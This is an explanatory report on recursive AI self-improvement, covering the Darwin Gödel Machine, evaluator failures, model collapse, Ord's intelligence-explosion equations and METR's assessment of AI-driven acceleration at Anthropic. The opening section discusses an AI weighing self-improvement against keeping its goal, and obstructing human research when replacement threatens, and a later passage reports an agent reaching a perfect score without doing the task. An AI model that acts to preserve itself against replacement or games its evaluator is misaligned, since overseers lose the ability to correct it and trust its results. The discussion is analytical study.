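Whether an AI should risk improving itself depends on how much it would gain and how likely it is to keep its goal. Suppose that an AI could achieve 1 unit of its goal as it is, 10 units if it improved and kept the same goal, and nothing if its goal changed. Improvement is then worth the risk if the chance of keeping the goal is above 10%. If the developers are about to replace the AI, so that it could achieve only 0.1 units by staying as it is, a chance above 1% is enough. The threat of replacement, which Salib gives as a reason to obstruct human research, is therefore also a reason to risk self-improvement.

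Some improvements also carry little risk of changing an AI's goals. Good suggested new equipment, and Salib's critics similarly point out that an AI could run faster or on more processors. Salib replies that this might require building a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and that a mind running at a very different speed might develop different priorities. But an AI could rent existing processors instead. It could also adopt a faster method that provably gives the same answers, which is the kind of rewrite a Gödel machine can most easily justify.

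An AI might try to improve itself in small steps and go back if its goals began to change. Salib answers that once the goals had changed, the AI would want to keep the new ones. This objection is good if the changed AI decides whether to go back, but weaker if an unchanged copy monitors each step and can undo it.

Salib's argument also applies only to agents that understand the risk and care about keeping their present goals. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic and ignorant agents would not refuse to improve themselves. If many different AIs existed, only those that did not refuse would improve.

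An AI can also be improved without wanting to be. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies are investing heavily in systems that refine themselves. People at those companies decide what the systems work on. Salib accepts that humans could push AI past the human level without self-improving AI. If a model refused to help build its successor, its developers could retrain it or use another model.

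## The Darwin Gödel Machine, which changes itself and then runs tests

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that rewrites its own code and judges the changes with programming tests instead of proofs. "Darwin" refers to natural selection, in which variations are also tried without advance knowledge of which will work.

### One round of the loop

The system modifies coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and Python code that gives the model its instructions and tools and processes its answers. An agent can rewrite this Python code, but not the model. The first agent was deliberately simple. Its model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could run commands on a computer, but could edit a file only by rewriting all of it.

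A round has five steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
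5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. The system discards the others.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 · (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + children)

The score is the fraction of tasks an agent solves, and "children" is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to choose it. An agent that solves only 20% can still be chosen.

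### What 80 rounds achieved

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to fix real problems in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of shorter exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run, the share of Polyglot tasks solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

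The improvements were ones a human programmer might have made. The editing tool gained commands to view selected lines and to replace a single passage. The agent also began to retry when it had changed only test files, and later to produce several solutions and have a model pick the best. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, but the scores then recovered.

Some of the gain was luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the small set of Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Such a gap is normal when someone picks the best of many agents by their scores on a few tasks. The 50% on SWE-bench may also be too high, because it comes from 200 tasks that guided the search.

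The researchers also ran reduced versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (small set) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

More than half of the improvement did not depend on recursion. When the starting agent wrote every change, so improved agents never helped make later ones, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. The archive mattered more, because without it one bad change held back every later agent.

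The remaining 10 or 11 points are evidence, though not very strong, of recursive self-improvement. The full SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as the run without self-improvement, and the researchers report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot. But about 51% of the agents the full system produced on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with about 33% when the starting agent wrote every change. This suggests the improved agents were better at modifying themselves.

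It is also unclear how well the improvements carry over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, where the search had used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks, the final agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. The Polyglot run may have mostly corrected o3-mini's weaknesses.

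### Later systems

These scores are now outdated. In April 2025, an open-source agent that people had designed around the same Claude model solved 51% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a better model, scored 77.2% on the full benchmark with only a command line and a tool for replacing text in files, well above what 80 rounds of rewriting had achieved with the older model.

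Several later systems changed how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, since an agent with a mediocre score may still be a good starting point. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

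Another system, A-Evolve-Training, trained the model itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes how the system spent several weeks giving a 30-billion-parameter model further training with no person involved. It proposed changes to the data and the training method, launched the training runs and selected what to keep. After four rounds it scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. People had still chosen the goal and what the system could vary.

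### What the system could not change

Four parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine stayed fixed, and each limited it in a different way:

- *The model.* Better code can help a model use the abilities it has, for instance by letting it check its work, but cannot supply reasoning that the model lacks. Gains should therefore level off once the code makes good use of the model.
- *The tests.* The search favours only changes that raise the score, and an agent with a perfect score can no longer become a parent. The design also assumes that an agent that is better at fixing other software is better at modifying itself.
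- *The outer loop.* A fixed program manages the archive and chooses the parents. The run averaged about four hours per new agent, and the better agents tended to cost more to run, so greater ability did not bring faster rounds. Letting the system redesign this loop would be expensive, because judging a new search method means running a whole search with it.
- *The sandbox.* The agents ran in an isolated environment with time limits and limited network access, so they could not alter the host computer or take unlimited computing time.

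The sandbox is a rule people imposed from outside. The model and the outer loop stayed fixed mainly because changing them would have cost too much, and a laboratory with more money could let a system modify both. The tests are harder to remove, because a system that changes itself needs some way to tell which changes are improvements.

### How an evaluator goes wrong

In a separate experiment with a different goal, one agent got a perfect score without doing the task. It ranked above an agent that had partly solved the problem honestly, which came second with 1.67 points out of 2. Such cases were more common when the agents could see the scoring code, but this one happened even though the code was hidden. A search that tries many changes and favours high scores will also find weaknesses in the scoring, even if nothing in the system is trying to cheat.

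An evaluator's ordinary mistakes also become more serious as a system improves. An evaluator might accept every real improvement but also 5% of useless changes. If one proposed change in ten is a real improvement, about 31% of the accepted changes are useless. Once the easy improvements are gone and only one proposed change in a hundred is a real improvement, 83% of the accepted changes are useless, although the evaluator is as accurate as before. An archive limits the damage, because the system can return to an older agent.

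Small improvements are also expensive to detect. For an agent that solves about half of its tasks, a score on 60 tasks typically varies by 6 percentage points by chance. That is precise enough to detect a rise from 20% to 50%, but not a rise of one point. Reducing the variation to half a point would take about 10,000 tasks, or about $58,000 per agent at the prices the researchers paid, and each further halving would quadruple the cost.

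### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves as judged by a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the standard for improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine is bounded, as are nearly all the systems they survey.

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests that run a program, judges such as another language model, and a model's confidence in its own answer. Self-improvement has worked best with the most reliable evaluators, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. In one study they cite, models from three companies criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside feedback. The changes became 55% less informative over the rounds, but a single outside check in the third round was enough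 for the models to start making progress again.

On this view, research is hard to automate because much of it has no reliable test. In another study in the survey, twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals and were consistently too optimistic. A model that judged proposals well would still need to think of good questions and notice when a question was no longer worth pursuing, because a system can keep raising its score without cheating long after the score has stopped measuring anything useful.

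Some developers therefore let the evaluator change too. The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves its agents and their evaluators together. An agent and its evaluator can come to share the same mistakes, and the score then rises only because they agree. A-Evolve-Training avoided a related problem. When its internal score kept reaching new highs but its results on the outside target did not improve, the system began to count a high internal score against a change. It could do this because it still had an outside result for comparison.

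### Training on one's own output

A model that learns only from what it writes has no outside comparison at all. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show why this alone does not lead to improvement. Let Q be the probabilities with which the present model produces each possible text, and R those of its successor. If the successor trains to predict the present model's output, its average error is:

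error = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the randomness of the current model's output, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures how much R differs from Q and is zero only when they are the same, so perfect training produces an exact copy.

Imperfect training produces a different model, but not necessarily a better one. In a simple mathematical model where each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the last, diversity falls by an average fraction of 1/N per generation. With 1,000 samples, half the diversity is lost after about 700 generations. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss in real models trained repeatedly on their own output, with rare kinds of text disappearing first. Other experiments avoided the loss by keeping the original data.

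Zenil had earlier argued that models decline if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. Chen and colleagues cite that argument, which Zenil and colleagues now correct. Suppose that each generation mixes some outside data with the previous model's output, and that an outside share of one-third removes one-third of the remaining error. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of it always remains. Both series shrink towards zero, but only the first has an unlimited total.

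These results are proved only for simplified models of training. In the mixing model, the outside data never change, so a successor can at best match them. Real systems can do better by selecting among their own outputs. A chess program can become superhuman by playing only against itself, because the rules determine who won. Zenil and colleagues agree, and count rules, proof checkers, tests and experiments as outside signals. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote their own changes, but the tests came from outside, so its progress doesn't contradict the argument.

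A more general theorem limits what any isolated system can learn. Computation can reveal new consequences of the data, but it cannot add information about the outside world that the data lacked. An isolated machine could keep proving theorems, but it could not learn the result of an experiment that nobody had run.

Zenil and colleagues also make a more contestable claim, that open-ended self-improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis", meaning that the system builds explicit structures such as programs or equations and tests them. They accept any neural network that does this as meeting the requirement, so an agent that writes and tests programs may already qualify, and the claim rules out little. Their title says only that the Singularity is not near without such synthesis. Their mathematics does not establish how fast a system with good outside signals could improve. According to Chen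 and colleagues, nobody knows how little outside information is enough.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, whose argument about undecidable improvements appears above, propose a different limit. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. His design for a self-reproducing machine contained a description of itself, which the machine followed as building instructions and copied for its offspring. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think lasting self-improvement has a similar threshold, which is a system's ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. They call this ability introspection.

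They start from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. For any computable procedure that turns programs into other programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. One such procedure simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified program. By Kleene's theorem, some program does all this to itself. They also prove, within their formal model, that a self-contained program able to direct every kind of change to itself must contain a description of its own working parts.

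They propose the threshold as a conjecture. Kleene's theorem guarantees that a self-modifying program of this kind exists, but not that its changes are improvements. Their view that present language models fall below the threshold is also a judgement, based on experiments and on how the models work. Current models can monitor their own reasoning to some extent, but nobody has shown that one can fully describe or simulate itself.

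Whether the threshold matters in practice depends on what counts as the system. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could read all of its own Python code but not the billions of numbers inside its model, and it still produced better successors. Natural selection led to human intelligence through organisms that carried a description of themselves in their DNA but could not simulate their own workings. People now improve AI without a complete description of their own brains. In all three cases, something outside the system tests the results, so a system below the proposed threshold may keep improving as long as it has good outside tests.

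## Ord's model of when a self-improving loop runs away

A loop that keeps improving can do so at a steady pace, slow down, or go faster and faster. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out which conditions lead to each outcome when AI helps to build its successors. He starts from an equation that economists often use for feedback loops:

dA/dt = k · A^r

- A is the capability of AI, and dA/dt is the amount it gains per year.
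- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If A doubles, the yearly gain becomes 2^r times as large.

At r = 1, twice the capability brings twice the yearly gain, so A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If r is above 1, the percentage grows with A, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. This is the hyperbolic growth that Thorstad disputes. The table shows A when it starts at 1 and k is 0.5:

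| r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 148 |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.87 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 2.00 | infinite | – |

At r = 1.1, A becomes infinite after 20 years, yet after one year it is only about 1% ahead of exponential growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to literally become infinite, but the equation may still describe much of the rise before something else takes over.

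### When AI supplies the research labour

The growth equation from earlier, dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β), has the same form. If the number of researchers L stays fixed, r is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find.

Now suppose that AI can do research as well as people can. Let A be its efficiency, meaning the research labour that each unit of computing power supplies, and let C be the computing power available. Then L = C · A, and the equation becomes:

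dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, r = 1 + λ − β. The loop runs away if λ is greater than β, because each improvement then adds more research labour than is needed to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If λ = 1, Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 for the American economy gives an r of −1.1, and A grows only about as fast as the square root of time. The β of 0.2 that fits computer chips gives an r of 1.8, so the loop runs away, but AI software needs its own estimate.

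Ord points out that this is, strictly speaking, an efficiency explosion, since it produces more AI researchers but not more intelligent ones. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also research how to raise its own intelligence.

The equation also leaves out some possible kinds of growth. If dA/dt = A · log A, A outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, for instance because they learn a little from one another. Ord thinks few processes would fall in this narrow zone if improvement were continuous.

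### Improvement in rounds

AI improves in steps, because someone has to design, train and test each better AI before it can help with the next. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises about every tenth of a second. Each step in building AI may take months or years.

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of the rounds, or generation times, and let G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on be the gains in A. Ord proves that A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if:

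- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … is infinite.

If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can end before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A never rises by more than that total. But if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and their gains add up to infinity, A passes every level before that time is up.

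Even if each round is shorter than the last, A may not become infinite by a finite date. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on add up to two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on add up to infinity. Larger gains per round cannot make up for this. If every round lasts three months and A doubles in one round, quadruples in the next, then rises 16-fold and so on, the time A takes to double shrinks towards zero, but A is still finite at every date.

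The theorem gives little indication of how dramatic a loop would be. In one of Ord's examples, round n lasts 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date. In another example, round n lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n. This loop does reach infinity, but it takes about 100 years, and in the first ten of them A rises by only about 10. The first loop is therefore far more worrying over the next few years. The theorem is useful in practice because it draws attention to generation time, which continuous models leave out.

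### Solomonoff's example with a three-month floor

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) gave an example of a loop whose rounds get shorter. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research behind this. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The rounds add up to four years, at which point the speed becomes infinite.

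The total changes if ideas get harder to find. In the growth equation with λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^β times as much research as the last, so each round lasts 2^β/2 times as long as the one before. At a β of 0.2, the rounds still add up to only about 4.7 years. At a β of 1, which is again the dividing line of r = 1, every round lasts two years and growth is exponential. At a β of 3.1, each round lasts more than four times as long as the one before.

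Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to produce a new chip:

| Time | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2× | 2× |
| 3 years | 4× | 4× |
| 3.5 years | 8× | 8× |
| 3.75 years | 16× | 16× |
| 4 years | infinite | 32× |
| 5 years | – | 512× |
| 6 years | – | 8,192× |

From then on, speed rises 16-fold every year, which is plain exponential growth. At the original pace, a 16-fold rise took eight years.

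Ord thinks there is very likely some floor on how long each improvement takes. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. AI can rewrite the code around a model in seconds, but he expects such quick improvements to run out if nothing else changes.

An AI company runs many such loops at once, so it has no single generation time. The theorem still rules out infinite growth if every route from one improvement to the next takes at least some minimum time.

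### Rounds that last a human generation

By the same test, people who improve their children do not create a runaway loop. Embryo selection is currently expected to add about 5 IQ points per round, but however large the gain, each round takes close to 30 years, so infinitely many rounds would take infinite time. The total gain is probably finite anyway, because each couple's genes limit the choice of embryos.

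The loop could still produce slow exponential growth for a time. If every generation were 10% more able than the last, ability would rise by about 0.3% a year. A machine that gained 10% every three months would improve by 46% a year. To match that, each human generation would have to be about 93,000 times as able as the last.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But researchers would still need years to develop and test each better drug or implant, and people would need time to make discoveries with it.

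### Ceilings and phases

A real loop would also meet a ceiling, a level of A that it cannot pass. Ord describes several possible ones:

- *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could not predict chaotic systems far ahead, and could lose a game that favoured its opponent.
- *Resources.* The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
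- *The type of hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- *The type of algorithm.* The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other program that uses the same computing power.
- *Training data.* The data may lack knowledge that people cannot easily put into words, or details of particular situations.
- *The starting point.* The AI that begins the loop may have weaknesses that stop it early.

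Different loops could therefore end at very different levels. Forecasters who assume that an intelligence explosion ends in perfect rationality also assume that it passes all the lower ceilings.

A simple equation for growth towards a ceiling K is dA/dt = kA · (1 − A/K). When A is 1% of K, it grows at 99% of the rate it would have without a ceiling, so early measurements would hardly reveal the ceiling.

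Ord finds it plausible that each round would raise A by a constant percentage. With a floor on generation time and a ceiling on capability, an explosion would then have four phases:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and A grows exponentially at a much faster, machine pace.
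4. A approaches its ceiling and levels off.

Growth is faster than exponential only in the second phase. If each round added a constant amount instead of a constant percentage, A would rise in a straight line after that phase. Neither version is very reassuring, because, as Ord notes, even if AI made progress ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, society would face a decade of change every year.

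### What the curve measures

There is no agreed unit of intelligence, and whether progress is faster than exponential depends on the scale used. In chess, for example, a steady rise in a player's rating is an exponential rise in their odds of beating a given opponent. But if neither of two scales can rise without limit unless the other does too, progress that reaches infinity on one also reaches it on the other.

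Some scales can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. An AI that fails at one task in 1,000 attempts 1,000 tasks per failure, on average. If it stopped failing altogether, that number would become infinite, although its accuracy would have risen only from 99.9% to 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, behaves in much the same way. It could become infinite while the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Unlimited efficiency also might not help with work that has no reliable test.

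Measurements over a limited period also can't show whether a loop will run away, because the theorem depends on all the rounds still to come. Even growth that rises from 10% a month to 20% and then 30% need not run away. If that pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which passes three trillion after two years but is finite at every date. Ord counts a measured r above 1 as limited evidence of a coming explosion, and suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

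### Computing power as a bottleneck

The formula r = 1 + λ − β assumes that research needs only labour, which AI can supply. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If AI produced ideas a hundred times faster but the company had the same chips, many of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

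How much this matters depends on whether more labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this by estimating the elasticity of substitution between the two, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Demirer and colleagues used the same measure for AI output and human effort.

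Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from their two models. In the first, which counts a laboratory's total computing power, labour and computing power are substitutes. The second accounts for the fact that experiments on the most advanced AI systems need more computing power as those systems grow. There, labour and computing power are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

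If labour and computing power have equal weight and AI multiplies labour by 100 while computing power stays fixed, research output rises about 30-fold with an elasticity of 2, but does not quite double with an elasticity of 0.5. Data from four companies are not enough to tell which elasticity is closer to the truth, especially as the companies were adding staff and chips at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, although this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

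More efficient algorithms would ease the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. But some of them may be useful only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the efficiency of basic model training has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If that pattern holds, algorithmic progress could slow when a company stops adding chips.

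### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency must increase further progress by more than 1%, which is the same as Ord's r being above 1. They rearrange it so that three numbers, multiplied together, must exceed 1:

- *The return to research*, which is λ/β in the growth equation. They put it at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year.
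- *The effect of efficiency on capability.* They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. A 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points.
- *The effect of capability on research.* This is the extra research effort that one more point on the index brings.

For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, a little over half of what is needed. If λ and β both equal 1, Ord's r would be about 0.56.

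Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker, but they expect each new point to help research more than earlier ones did. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a note also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the calculation as a loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

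An acceleration could also be temporary. If AI improves only some of the algorithms that training depends on, the others will eventually limit progress. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest.

Money could strengthen the loop, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a model of the whole economy. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of research in other fields, growth becomes infinite within six years. By Ord's theorem, a minimum generation time would keep that growth finite, though still very fast. New chip factories and power stations take years to build, so each round of the revenue loop would probably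 take longer than a round of the software loop.

### Efficiency and capability

Ord's efficiency explosion produces more researchers of the same quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one.

Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improved, the tasks left to people would limit overall progress, while improving capability alone would force AI to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Research can keep accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

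Many papers, including this one, use r for a different quantity from Ord's. For efficiency, theirs is λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. To convert it:

Ord's r = 1 + β · (λ/β − 1)

Both versions equal 1 at the same point, but they differ elsewhere. Tadepalli compares the new estimate with earlier ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025). The last column of the table converts them, assuming that λ is 1 and A stands for efficiency:

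| Estimate | Based on | λ/β (range) | Ord's r (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | 0.80 (0.1 to 1.1) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | 1.07 (−0.2 to 1.6) |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 1.17 (−0.5 to 1.7) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 1.21 (0.6 to 1.5) |
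| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 1.47 (1.1 to 1.7) |

Most of the central values are above 1, but nearly all the ranges span 1. The values also depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If research inputs instead tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume when they include computing power for experiments, the estimate of 1.07 would fall to about 0.84 and Ord's r to 0.8.

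For capability, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45, also with a threshold of 1. This estimate relies on METR's time horizon. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still requires people. Two doublings would reduce the share of work left to people from 40% to about 6%.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both kinds of progress were fast enough in 49% of them, and efficiency was the slower kind in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it cannot show whether Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck would stop the loop.

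### Whether the loop is five to ten times too weak

The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a 2026 essay on the economist Noah Smith's blog, he argues that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to become superhuman in areas where a computer can check the answers, such as formal mathematics, but doubts that it will run away in general without a major conceptual breakthrough.

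Part of Naam's evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Without human help, its models completed 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes, compared with several hours on METR's tests. Some gap is expected, because research inside a company is messier than a benchmark. But the horizon also hardly changed over the first seven months of 2026, which is a more serious problem for Tadepalli's estimate. That estimate depends on how fast the horizon grows, and a flat horizon on real research would bring the capability return close to zero. However, the data cover only seven months at one company.

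Naam's range may be closer to Cunningham and colleagues' result than it looks. Their formula gives the following answers for different gains in researchers' productivity over the same 16 points:

| Productivity gain from AI | How much stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.8 times |
| 2-fold | 3.6 times |
| 1.4-fold | 7.3 times |

Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. The fourfold figure could also fit Naam's range, because labour is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making people four times as productive raises the total only about 1.6-fold, and the loop would have to become about five times stronger.

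Others think the gains are larger. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that Anthropic's researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive with coding agents, because contributors there merge eight times as much code per day as before. Smith doesn't take a side on whether the loop will run away, since Naam's case rests on many assumptions. He also doubts the answer matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way.

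All these calculations average over more than a year of progress, which could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each would have raised productivity by about 19%. That is above the 15% threshold, provided that research effort as a whole rose as much as staff productivity.

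## Anthropic's use of AI to build AI in 2026

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the loop has recently become stronger, because most AI research takes place inside companies. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal records from 12 August to 29 October. METR tried to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

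### What METR examined

The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount, how much code employees produced and Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI was helping. It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models for the work.

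In return for access, METR agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether its own findings depended on it. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### The pace before and after October 2025

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

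METR's overall judgement, which took the interviews and internal data into account, was that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be only about 1.2 times the old pace. METR considers this guess very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration.

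Employees told METR that AI mostly helps people do research and seldom makes contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This is some evidence against Whitfill and Wu's worry that a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow AI research. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more data, and is not confident in its conclusion. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic removed the detailed analysis.

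### How firm the estimate is

Much of the evidence for the acceleration comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Anthropic estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that, with only the public models, one could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the usual rate.

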